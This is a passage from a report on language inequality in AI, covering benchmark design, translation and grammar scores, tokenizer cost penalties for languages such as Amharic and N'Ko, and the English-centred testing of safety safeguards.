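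The number of existing models is one of the 29 features, so a language gets a lower readiness score partly because developers have neglected it. If anything, this makes 597 an underestimate. More seriously, the index places each language at a single point on the map and assigns it the income and schooling of the surrounding region. An Indigenous language of California is scored on California's wealth, whether or not its speakers share in it. This could make some languages look readier than they are, and experts noticed much the same mistake with Welsh and Irish.

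### Quality

Tests of a model's output are closer to what speakers experience, but the result depends on the test. Burkert and colleagues tested models on translation and on judging whether sentences were grammatical. For the second test, linguists wrote sentences around rules that English doesn't have and kept the ones that models did worst on. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. Many models that translated competently scored close to chance, and most of their mistakes were accepting ungrammatical sentences. They would do better on ordinary text, but a good translation score doesn't mean that a model can proofread.

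The translation test scores only the English that comes back, so it can miss a clumsy Fijian sentence in between. Burkert and colleagues checked the method by comparing its scores with professional annotators' judgments.

M-GATE leaves out languages without a settled written standard. Kurdish, for example, has no score because it has two competing standards and two scripts. Languages like this may be among the hardest for AI to handle well.

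### Counting people or counting languages

A single figure for many languages requires a decision about how much each language should count. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, made this decision explicit in a formula. They measure performance in each language as a fraction of the best possible, from 0 to 1. Each language then gets a weight:

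weight = n^τ ÷ (the sum of n^τ over all languages)

Here n is a language's number of speakers, and τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. The overall score is the sum, over all languages, of weight times performance. When τ is 1, each language's weight is its share of all speakers, so people count equally. When τ is 0, n^τ is 1 for every language, so languages count equally.

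In a hypothetical example, language A has 90 million speakers, B has 9 million and C has 1 million. AI works perfectly in A, half as well in B and not at all in C.

| Language | Performance | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.5 | Weight, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90 million) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| B (9 million) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| C (1 million) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| **Overall score** | | **0.95** | **0.81** | **0.50** |

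Consider a population where 90% of people speak one language, 9% a second and 1% a third, and an AI system that scores 1, 0.5 and 0 in those languages respectively. The system's average score is about 0.95 if every person counts equally, which makes the divide look almost closed, but only 0.5 if every language counts equally.

The choice of τ also affects which language a developer should improve first. Suppose a developer can raise performance by 0.1 in either B or C. The improvement in B is worth nine times as much if people count equally, but if languages do, the two are worth the same and the developer might as well choose the cheaper one.

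Blasi and colleagues found the same effect with real languages in 2021. When every speaker counted equally, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish ranked near the top of the list for further work, though technology already served them fairly well. Counting every language equally favoured small ones such as North Sámi and Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia. A balance between the two favoured large, neglected languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Kurdish.

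The right value of τ depends on what someone cares about, so no experiment can determine it. A health ministry that wants as many people as possible to understand medical advice has good reason to set it near 1. Someone who thinks a language is worth keeping however few people speak it would set it near 0. Anyone who reports a single figure without saying how much each language counts is making this choice for the reader.

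*GlobalBench* (2023), a project to track progress across 6,671 languages, reports both versions of the score. It adds a Gini coefficient because an average can hide inequality. If AI worked half as well as possible in all three invented languages, the language-weighted score would still be 0.5, but the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.44 to 0. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies the same formula and a Gini coefficient to India's languages.

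The formula counts languages without test results as zero, which is a practical weakness. The question-answering tests that Blasi and colleagues used covered only 17 of about 6,500 languages. Even perfect answers in all 17 would have produced a language-weighted score of less than 0.003. The score will rise if researchers publish tests for more languages, even when the AI hasn't changed.

### Price and use

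Researchers can compare prices by counting the tokens a model needs for similar content in different languages. In the Rwandan study, answers in Kinyarwanda took about 30% more tokens than answers in English. If a developer halves its price per token, the absolute gap in price also halves, but the relative gap remains because a Kinyarwanda answer still costs about 30% more than an English one. Token counts don't measure the quality of an answer or its price relative to a person's income.

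The share of people who use AI comes closest to showing whether they benefit from it, but it usually doesn't show which language they use it in. Microsoft's AI User Share, for instance, measures use by country. A Breton speaker who asks a chatbot questions in French counts as a user in France, so the figure can rise without anyone using AI in Breton.

Simons and colleagues wanted a worldwide measure of how much people use each language digitally, but expected data on use to be much harder to get than data on support. Companies advertise the languages they support but rarely publish how much people use each one. People also send text messages in languages that no tool supports, so a lack of support doesn't mean a lack of use.

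### Errors in the data

Language classifiers' mistakes can distort trends as well as totals. Suppose a small language's collection holds 100 genuine web pages and 1,000 wrongly identified as being in that language. If a better classifier cuts the mistakes to 100, the recorded total falls from 1,100 pages to 200. The language appears to have lost more than 80% of its text, even though the number of genuine pages hasn't changed.

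Blasi and colleagues assume that each language has a standard form that all its speakers understand and accept, which they admit is an oversimplification. Where they had data on dialects, question-answering systems worked about 10% less well for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya. The systems also worked less well in spoken varieties of Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic. If a count includes Moroccans as Arabic speakers, they appear to have excellent AI, even if it handles Moroccan Arabic (Darija) badly.

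Occhini and colleagues count everyone who speaks a language, first or later, so a bilingual person is counted once for each language. They do this because too few languages have estimates limited to first-language speakers. Many people also grow up with several languages, so picking one as their first is arbitrary. According to Grützner-Zahn and colleagues, many of Ethnologue's speaker figures are out of date, cover only first-language speakers or infer people's language from their citizenship.

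A people-weighted score can understate access to good AI when people speak more than one language. Suppose that everyone who speaks B or C, in the example above, also speaks A. All 100 million people can then use AI that works perfectly, so a measure of whether people can get good AI in some language they know would be 1. The people-weighted score is about 0.95, whether people are counted only under their first language or under every language they speak. The language-weighted score stays at 0.5, because AI in B and C is no better than before.

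Blasi and colleagues call their weights "demand", but they reflect only numbers of speakers or languages, not what people have asked for. Which languages get tools is no better a guide to demand. Occhini and colleagues mention that in 2013 Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for the Star Trek films, before Somali or Igbo had one.

Occhini and colleagues say that a high EQUATE score doesn't mean a community wants AI tools, and that only direct work with speakers can establish whether it does. EQUATE's 597 languages therefore shouldn't be treated as a list of communities waiting for AI. Simons and colleagues add that most people are multilingual and use each of their languages for particular purposes. They may not want full digital support in every one.

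## Is the gap in quality between languages closing?

The gap in quality is closing in the languages that researchers test repeatedly, at least for the strongest models. The improvement is clearest in translation and reasoning. Knowledge of local matters is improving less evenly, and hardly anyone has measured quality in the thousands of languages that no benchmark covers.

### Translation

The best evidence of change over time comes from the round-trip translation test by Burkert and colleagues. They had 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, translate 100 short English sentences into other languages and back. Three smaller LLMs judged how much of each sentence's meaning survived, and the main results use the 50 hardest sentences.

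The judges only compare English with English, so they don't need to know Fijian. Their average ratings of 300 round-trip translations correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists, and agreement was about as good for low-resource languages as for the others.

Scores rose over the period, mostly in the languages with the least digital support and web text:

| Languages | Start of period | End of period |
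|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Low-resource | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Gap | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The best recent models do better than this, scoring about 0.74 in low-resource languages. GPT-5.5, the top scorer, averages about 0.89 across the nine high-resource languages, so the gap for the best models is probably around 0.15. Comparing 0.74 with the 0.33 at the start would exaggerate the progress, because 0.33 is an average for early models and 0.74 describes only the best recent ones.

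High-resource languages also had little room to improve, since no score can exceed 1. One way to allow for this is to compare how far scores fall short of 1. In high-resource languages, this shortfall shrank from 0.18 to 0.15, or by about a sixth. In low-resource languages, it shrank from 0.67 to 0.49, or by more than a quarter. Low-resource languages therefore improved faster by this measure too, though their shortfall is still more than three times as large.

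The trend compares different models at different dates, and few of them came out before 2025, so the starting figures are uncertain. The mix of companies also changed over the period. The researchers work for RWS, which sells language services and has some interest in showing that models still need human linguists, though rapid improvement in small languages doesn't obviously serve that interest. RWS keeps the test sentences private to stop developers training on them, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

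The test sentences are harder than most everyday messages. Models did worst on sentences with implied meaning and on those where the reader had to work out which of two people of the same gender did what. Across all models and languages, the average score was 0.62 for sentences with implied meaning and 0.79 for simple sentences included as a check.

The gap between languages is probably wider for people who use cheaper models than the leading models' scores suggest. Translation quality rose with the cost of running a model (rank correlation of 0.71). Reasoning before answering improved translation in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.05, but it also uses more tokens.

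A language's share of the web predicts its score well, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation is 0.84 without the Indo-European languages, so it is not just a result of European languages having both more text and better scores. However, it uses each language's average score across models of all dates, so it can't show whether web share matters less than it used to.

### Grammar

Twenty-nine of the 53 models did no better than chance on the deliberately hard grammar test by Burkert and colleagues. The test includes only sentences that at least two of a panel of five models got wrong. One Fijian example, about eating fish, uses *kana* ("to eat") where the grammar requires *kania* ("to eat something").

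The same models did far better on errors not selected for difficulty, scoring between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on the hard sentences with 0.36, scored 0.94 on the ordinary ones. The hard test is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can catch common mistakes in a letter or a school essay.

These scores also can't show whether the gap between languages is closing, because each language has its own set of sentences, and the Fijian set may be harder or easier than the German one. They can show change over time within a single language. In Nepali, for example, newer models tend to score higher.

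Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used a simpler test in 101 languages. They gave models pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" do in English, and checked which sentence the model considered more probable. Guessing would give 50%. They tested each model before and after the later training that turns it into a chatbot. These are the averages for the largest model in each of six open families:

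| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Before chatbot training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

Chatbot training lowered scores by about 3 percentage points in both the top and bottom groups. But the bottom group started only 15 points above chance, so it lost 18% of its advantage over guessing, while the top group lost 7%.

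Newer models have made only modest progress in the bottom group. After chatbot training, Google's Gemma 3 scored 61.7% there and its successor, Gemma 4, scored 61.1%. Alibaba's Qwen improved from 61.6% to 65.6% between versions.

The bottom group includes extinct languages such as Gothic, so its average is a poor guide to how models handle small living languages. Models may also know more than the basic test detects. Scores rose, most of all for low-resource languages, when Chen and Jumelet introduced each sentence with a short phrase in the same language, such as the equivalent of "This is a sentence in German".

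### Faulty tests

Some of the reported gap between languages came from faulty tests. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined a popular set of 250 school maths problems, professionally translated into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English but 80.0% in French. It solved 95.2% in Swahili, which has far less text online than French, so there was clearly something wrong with the test.

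One problem was that the scoring program misread some numbers. A French speaker may write two thousand as 2.000, which the program read as 2. Reading French numbers correctly raised GPT-5's score from 80.0% to 90.0%. The program also couldn't recognize Bengali numerals. Fixing that raised the Bengali score of one version of Gemma 3 from 45.2% to 86.4%, although the model's answers hadn't changed.

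The other problem was mistranslation. One English question asked how many girls were not in the scouts, but the German version asked how many were. Another translation changed Tuesday to Thursday, though most models inferred the correct day. Peter and colleagues corrected the translations and clarified 22 of the English questions. GPT-5 then scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, a difference of three questions.

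After both corrections, the strongest models did almost equally well in all 11 languages. The gap between the best and worst language was 1.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weaker models still had large gaps. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

The corrections may have removed some real difficulties along with the errors. The team looked for questions that most of the strong models got wrong, had Gemini retranslate them, and checked whether models could now solve them. If not, they retranslated the question again or reworded the original. A well-translated question that was hard for models in Telugu could have become easier this way.

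Fixing only the way the program read numbers avoids this risk. With that fix, GPT-5 scored lower in other languages than in English, by between 2.0 points in Spanish and 7.6 in French. The mistranslations still affect these figures, so the true gap probably lies between them and the corrected results.

School arithmetic also reveals little about the best models, since they now solve nearly all of it. Peter and colleagues expect that harder tests could still show large gaps. They warn that models may have seen the arithmetic problems during training, particularly in English.

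The errors in this test mostly made models look worse in other languages than they actually were. Tests in smaller languages may contain such errors more often, because fewer people can check them and many of the tests rely on machine translation. Researchers who find a large gap in a small language therefore need to rule out errors in the test before they attribute the gap to the model.

### Why a wider gap can mean better transfer

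Even with a sound test, the gap between two languages' scores can be misleading. As with counts of models, the gap can grow even as the lower score becomes a larger share of the higher one.

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between English and other languages was 2.7 points for the smallest version of Gemma 3 and 6.4 for the largest. The smallest version had a smaller gap mainly because it got so few questions right in any language.

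Dividing one score by the other helps, but the result still depends on how many of the questions a model finds easy. Bajpai and colleagues therefore propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, which they calculate as follows:

1. They ask the model each question ten times in a source language, usually English, and ten times in each of the other languages.
2. For each question, they record the share of correct answers in the source language (*s*) and the average share in the other languages (*t*).
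3. They find the straight line through zero, *t* = *ms*, that best fits all the questions. Its slope is *m* = Σ*st* ÷ Σ*s*².
4. They take the area under the line as *s* goes from 0 to 1, and double it so that perfect transfer scores 1:

HAT = 2 ∫₀¹ *ms* d*s* = *m*

If a model with a HAT score of 0.8 always gets a question right in English, it would get it right about 80% of the time in other languages. The score gives equal weight to every level of difficulty, so a model doesn't score higher just because it finds more of the questions easy. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored 0.58 and the largest scored 0.77, so more of the larger model's ability carried over to other languages.

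A model can also score higher in other languages without being better at transferring knowledge between them. On a test of factual recall, the smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS answered 18.0% of questions correctly in languages other than the source, and the larger one answered 25.4%. Both had a HAT score of about 0.82. The larger model had learned more facts, but about the same proportion of its knowledge carried over.

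Bajpai and colleagues compared older and newer models among a set of 20 and found that the median HAT score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 in mathematics and from 0.75 to 0.93 in knowledge and reasoning. Their main method groups a newer model with the older ones if it performs like them, which makes progress look more consistent than it was, but they still found progress when they divided the models strictly by date.

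The researchers used the corrected version of the maths problems, so the mistranslations that Peter and colleagues found don't explain the result. Contamination might explain some of it, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, and the model with the best transfer overall was Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Factual recall showed no similar rise. In that test, models answer questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. The questions are posed in 11 other languages, and the models can't search the web. Transfer averaged 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't. In the other two tests, sharing a script made little difference. It seems that a model can apply a method of reasoning in many languages but may fail to recall a fact when the question is in a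 different script.

Bajpai and colleagues consider this failure less important in practice because models can usually look facts up. But looking things up won't help much with local knowledge that nobody has put online in any language, which is a common problem for low-resource languages.

For a speaker of a small language, the quality of the answers probably matters more than the HAT score. The largest Gemma 3 gives that speaker better answers than the smallest one, even though its gap with English is wider. The gap matters more to someone who competes for work or university places with people who use AI in English. The HAT score is most useful to developers, who need to know whether a better result comes from improved transfer or just from a more capable model.

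### Local knowledge

Tests translated from English mostly cover topics that matter to people who write tests in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) instead collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from sources such as school exams, professional certificates and driving tests. The questions come from 86 countries and are in 91 languages, 32 of them African. GPT-5.5 translated each question into English, so the researchers could test a model on the same question in both languages.

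These are some of the average scores across all the languages, in percent. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 | 64.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 58.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 47.0 |

Most open models did worse in the original language than in English, but the best commercial models did better, possibly because a model can retrieve a local fact more easily when the question uses the same words as the training text.

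Faulty translation probably explains some of the difference too. Gemini scored 5.6 points higher in the original language even in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the answer is the same everywhere and local wording should matter little. Nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's translations. If errors in them lowered the English scores, the results overstate how well models do in other languages relative to English.

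The questions whose answers are the same everywhere also give some evidence of change between generations of open models:

| Model | Original language | English translation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6 | 58.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 69.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.1 | 69.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 64.0 | 68.8 | 4.8 |

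The gap narrowed in both model families, but only Gemma's users clearly benefited from the new generation. Gemma 4 improved in English and improved even more in the other languages. Qwen 3.5 did slightly worse than the largest Qwen 3 in the other languages, and its gap narrowed because its English score fell by almost three points.

Larger models have smaller gaps in this table, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of this pattern across all the open models they tested. Apertus, a Swiss open model, had a gap of 9.2 points at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

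#### Facts that are hard to find in English

The researchers also separated widely documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from facts found mainly in local sources, such as those about traditional instruments, folk practices and minor historical figures. The four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the local facts.

Newer models haven't clearly reduced this difference. From the largest Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, scores in the original language rose from 68.5% to 80.0% on widely documented facts and from 46.9% to 57.0% on local ones, leaving local facts slightly further behind. Qwen's score on local facts barely changed, from 43.1% to 43.0%. These results fit the lack of progress in factual recall that Bajpai and colleagues found.

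The local questions may just be harder, even for people who live there. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions, partly by judging whether the main English reference works cover a fact. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of the questions they checked, so the division between the two groups is imprecise.

Some facts seem to be missing from models altogether. On 13.6% of the questions about particular places, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest proportion of such questions. Translating them into English would not help, because the models can't answer them in English either.

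The model with the best overall score may also be the wrong choice for a particular language. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first overall, but other models beat it in 36 of the 91 languages, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The rankings for Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe differed most from the overall ranking. All are African languages except Maithili, which is spoken in India and Nepal. A clinic in Ghana that wants a chatbot to answer in Ewe should therefore test several models in Ewe instead of relying on a global ranking.

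### Languages with no benchmark

The 91 languages in INCLUDE-2.0 are a little over 1% of the world's languages, and they are not typical, because the test relies on exam papers or similar material and so favours languages that schools and public bodies use. Of the 30 languages that Burkert and colleagues tested, at least 28 are in the top two levels of the Digital Language Support scale, which only 128 of 7,829 languages had reached in 2022. Fijian does badly in their test, but it has more digital support than almost all of the languages they left out.

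Extending the trend between web share and translation quality is one way to guess how models perform in untested languages. German has about 60,000 times Fijian's share of the web and scores 0.88, compared with 0.29 for Fijian, a difference of roughly 0.12 for each tenfold increase in share. At that rate, a language with a tenth of Fijian's share would score about 0.17, averaged over all the models. The best models would probably do better, but the estimate is still bleak for languages with almost no text online.

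However, being closely related to a large language can make a big difference for a smaller one. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on reading comprehension in 12 languages. In one question, a short passage says that Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the model has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each model answered the full set of questions 40 times in each language, and 40 native speakers of each language answered them too.

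| Language | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Grok-3 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

GPT-4o did better in Catalan, a minority language in Spain, than in English. DeepSeek-V3 also did very slightly better in Catalan, while Grok-3 did better in English. All three models did worst in Japanese, although Japanese has far more text online than Catalan. Across the 12 languages, accuracy was higher in those with vocabulary close to Spanish. Current models would probably score higher in all of them, so these results are mainly useful for comparing languages.

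Models may therefore work much better in an untested language that resembles Spanish or Portuguese than its few web pages would suggest. Warlpiri can't benefit in the same way because none of the related Australian Aboriginal languages has much text either. Estimates based only on the amount of text will be too pessimistic for some languages and too optimistic for others.

The gap may also be widening between small languages that have tests and those that don't. Developers can see when a new model gets worse in Kinyarwanda or Nepali and can try to fix it, but they have no such warning for most languages. This risk is plausible, but nobody can measure it without testing those languages.

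Round-trip translation could be a fairly easy first test, because it needs only English sentences and a model that will attempt the language. But it has a serious weakness when the researchers can't read the language, because a model could score highly even if it left the English almost unchanged or translated it into a better-known neighbouring language before translating it back. A speaker of the language would still have to read the model's translations.

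## Price and safeguards in different languages

A model that scores equally well on accuracy tests in English and Amharic can still give Amharic speakers a worse service. The Amharic answer may cost several times as much and take several times as long to appear, and less of the conversation fits within the model's context limit. The developer may also have tested the model's safeguards mainly in English.

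### How developers build a tokenizer

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) describes the usual method. A program starts with a vocabulary of single letters and searches a large collection of text for the two pieces that most often appear side by side. It adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new piece, then repeats the search until the vocabulary is full, at about 200,000 pieces for OpenAI's GPT-6.1.

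In English text, "t" and "h" would soon merge into "th", and "th" and "e" into "the". GPT-6.1 has one token for "meeting" but uses two, "mö" and "tet", for the Swedish *mötet*, which is rarer in the training text.

The program always joins the most frequent pair in the whole collection, so it rarely joins pieces from a language with little text. A language written in the Latin alphabet can reuse pieces that came from English or French, but one with its own script can't. Many tokenizers also start from bytes instead of letters, and each letter of Ge'ez, the script of Amharic and Tigrinya, takes up three bytes. If the program never joined those bytes, a single letter becomes three tokens.

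A language's script can affect how many tokens it needs as much as the amount of text available in it. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study by the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research, gives the example of Asturian, a small language of northern Spain. Common Crawl records no Asturian pages, yet the language needs fairly few tokens because it uses Latin letters and resembles Italian and other Romance languages.

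### Higher bills, slower answers and less room

A model produces its answer one token at a time, so extra tokens slow it down as well as raising the bill and using up its limit. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted the tokens that 11 tokenizers needed for the same sentences in English and 19 African languages. These are some results for GPT-5's tokenizer:

| Language | Tokens per word (English = 1) | Words that fit in 128,000 tokens |
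|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 105,108 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 77,821 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 56,680 |
| Bambara, Latin letters | 1.98 | 53,033 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 46,565 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 14,272 |
| Bambara, N'Ko script | 8.92 | 11,781 |

The two rows for Bambara, a language of Mali, show how much the script affects the token count. Bambara text takes more than four times as many tokens per word in N'Ko, an alphabet invented for Bambara and related languages, as it does in Latin letters.

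The first column also gives a rough idea of the delay. Somide didn't time any models, but if a model produces tokens at a steady rate, an answer with seven times as many tokens takes seven times as long. The limit on tokens matters most in long conversations. An Indian investor quoted by IT之家 gives the example of tutoring, which depends on knowing what a student has got wrong before. In some languages, that history reaches the limit much sooner. A higher limit fits more text in every language, but English keeps the same relative advantage.

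### What one worker would pay

Suppose a question takes 400 tokens in English and the answer takes 900. Somide lists GPT-5's prices in June 2026 as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the question costs $0.001 and the answer $0.009, or 1 cent in total. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, the same exchange costs 3 cents.

Now suppose that someone needs 500 such exchanges a month for work. The wages in this table are assumptions, chosen to represent a rich country and a poor one:

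| Language of use | Monthly wage | Monthly bill | Share of wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $3,000 | $5 | 0.17% |
| English | $150 | $5 | 3.3% |
| Language needing three times the tokens | $150 | $15 | 10% |

The share of wages in the last row is 60 times the share in the first. Wages account for a factor of 20 and the tokenizer for a factor of 3, so AI would still be much less affordable in the poor country even if the same text took the same number of tokens in every language. Exchange rates can also make AI less affordable because providers set their prices in dollars. By Somide's figures, the dollar rose from 900 to 1,360 Nigerian naira between January 2024 and June 2026, which made the same price in dollars 51% higher in naira.

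Many people don't pay by the token because they use a free chatbot or a fixed subscription. The company then absorbs the extra cost of languages that need more tokens. It earns less from each user who writes in one, which gives it another reason to neglect those languages. A clinic or school that builds its own tool usually does pay by the token. Bilingual speakers can avoid the surcharge by writing in English, but that doesn't support the use of their other language.

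### Cost per character, per word and per meaning

*Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the tokenizer behind ChatGPT and GPT-4 used about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Italian as for the same text in English, and 2.6 times as many in Bulgarian. The largest difference across all the languages and tokenizers tested was roughly fifteenfold. Ahia and colleagues showed the same year, in 22 languages, that these differences make users of some languages pay more and reach a model's limit sooner (cited in Somide).

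In 2026, Burkert and colleagues tested recent tokenizers by joining each language's test sentences into one long message, sending it to each model and dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens billed. European languages close to English cost about 1.1 times as much per character as English, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean about 2.5 to 4.7 times as much. With Google's tokenizer, the most expensive language was Tigrinya, at 3.4 times the cost of English. With Mistral's and Nvidia's tokenizers, the cost for the same set of languages reached 10 to 13 times that of English. Text in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's.

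The comparison between providers is sound because each tokenizer received the same Khmer text. Comparisons between languages are less reliable because a character carries more meaning in some scripts than in others. Suppose an English sentence has 100 characters and takes 25 tokens, while its Chinese translation has 30 characters and takes three times as many tokens per character. The translation then takes about 23 tokens in total, so it is slightly cheaper than the English sentence.

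Counting tokens per word, as Somide does, has a similar weakness, because one Zulu word often expresses what takes several words in English. GPT-5's tokenizer uses an average of 1.22 tokens per English word and 2.75 per Zulu word. If a ten-word English sentence became six words in Zulu, it would grow from about 12 tokens to 16.5, an increase of 35% rather than the 126% that the table suggests. Somide attributes the high figures for languages such as Zulu and Xhosa to their complex words, but counting per word may account for some of the difference.

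The fairest way to compare languages is by the total number of tokens for the same content. Silfverström ran 3,000 matching sentences through 12 of the newest models and found that Swedish cost between 32% and 68% more than English, and Finnish up to twice as much as English. Even speakers of languages with plenty of text in prosperous countries therefore pay a surcharge, though it is probably much smaller than the one for Amharic.

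### Longer reasoning

The number of tokens a model uses for reasoning also depends on the language. Bajpai and colleagues asked models the same questions in a source language, such as English, and in other languages. They report that reasoning in the other languages was about 5% longer on mathematics and 15% to 20% longer in most other settings, though their six individual comparisons range from 2% shorter to 19% longer. They tested only two Gemini models, in languages with far more available text than Fijian.

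At least 95% of the reasoning was in English whatever the language of the question, so most of it is not subject to the tokenizer penalty. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens to reason and 200 to answer in English. In a language that needs three times as many tokens for the answer and 15% more for reasoning, it would use 1,150 to reason and 600 to answer. If the provider bills for both, the user pays 46% more than in English, rather than three times as much. Long reasoning therefore narrows the relative gap but raises the bill in every language.

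### Are lower prices and better tokenizers removing the penalty?

Tokenizers have improved, but unevenly. Somide gives these figures for tokens per word, again with English as 1:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara, N'Ko script | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

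Amharic's penalty has shrunk sharply in Llama 4 and Gemma 4, which suggests that developers can fix the problem for a script by including enough of it. N'Ko's penalty hasn't shrunk in any of these four. Alibaba's Qwen 3 does better, at 5.96, with a smaller vocabulary than GPT-5's.

The improvement for widely spoken languages began earlier. Chiu (2026) found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, used 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while newer tokenizers use less than four times as many. The first figure may be inflated, since Japanese is written without spaces between words and the count depends on how a program divides the text into words.

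Arnett et al. (2025) found in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* that a larger vocabulary alone did not reduce the penalty, but that choosing the best size for each language did. Letting tokens extend across the spaces between words also helped. Somide attributes Llama 4's progress to its larger vocabulary, but Meta also trained it on ten times as much multilingual text as its predecessor, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

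The largest gaps in token counts between languages remain about as wide as in 2023. According to IT之家, the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research tested 200 languages and found that one model used up to 17 times as many tokens in some as in others.

Falling prices help everyone who pays by the token, but they cut the English bill too. Somide estimated the yearly cost of a service that handles a million queries a month, with 1,000 words in each question and each answer:

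| Language | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | $182,700 | $20,100 |
| Amharic | $1,345,300 | $49,500 |
| Bambara, N'Ko script | $1,629,700 | $175,000 |

Switching from GPT-5 to Gemma 4 makes the service about nine times cheaper in English and 27 times cheaper in Amharic. For Amharic, a factor of nine comes from the lower price per token and the remaining factor of three from the better tokenizer. For N'Ko, almost the whole saving comes from the lower price per token.

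The Amharic service is therefore far more affordable with Gemma 4, but it still costs about 2.5 times as much as the English one.

The cheaper model may also be worse. In M-GATE, models that cost more to run tended to translate better, so mistakes may cost a user the money saved on tokens. Somide found no significant correlation between the token penalty and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 African languages, and concludes that builders can choose a more efficient tokenizer without sacrificing quality. But that result compares languages within one model, so it can't show what happens when someone changes models.

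The lack of correlation shows that high prices and poor quality can occur separately. Wolof, a Senegalese language written in the Latin alphabet, needs only 1.52 times as many tokens per word as English, but GPT-4o averaged 37% on three tests in it. GPT-4o averaged 59% in Amharic, which has nearly five times Wolof's token penalty.

### Safeguards

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many platforms use AI to find and remove hate speech. Both safeguards need examples in the languages people use. The Frontier Model Forum reported in July 2026 that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. Safety tests also cover few languages, and tests for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English.

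Some of what a model learns from safety training in English probably carries over to other languages, as other skills do. But the Forum cites emerging evidence that safeguards work less well outside English, and says it is unclear whether the models or the separate filters around them are at fault. If a language has no tests, developers don't know how reliably a model refuses harmful requests in it. The model might refuse harmless questions and answer some that it should refuse.

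Testing more languages takes more than translating the English questions. What counts as harmful can depend on local laws and customs, and evaluators need to know both the language and the danger being tested. Few people know both, even for fairly large languages. Automated grading is only a partial substitute. When Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test in ten languages, automated grades differed materially from human experts' grades in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum suggests full testing for priority languages and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource ones.

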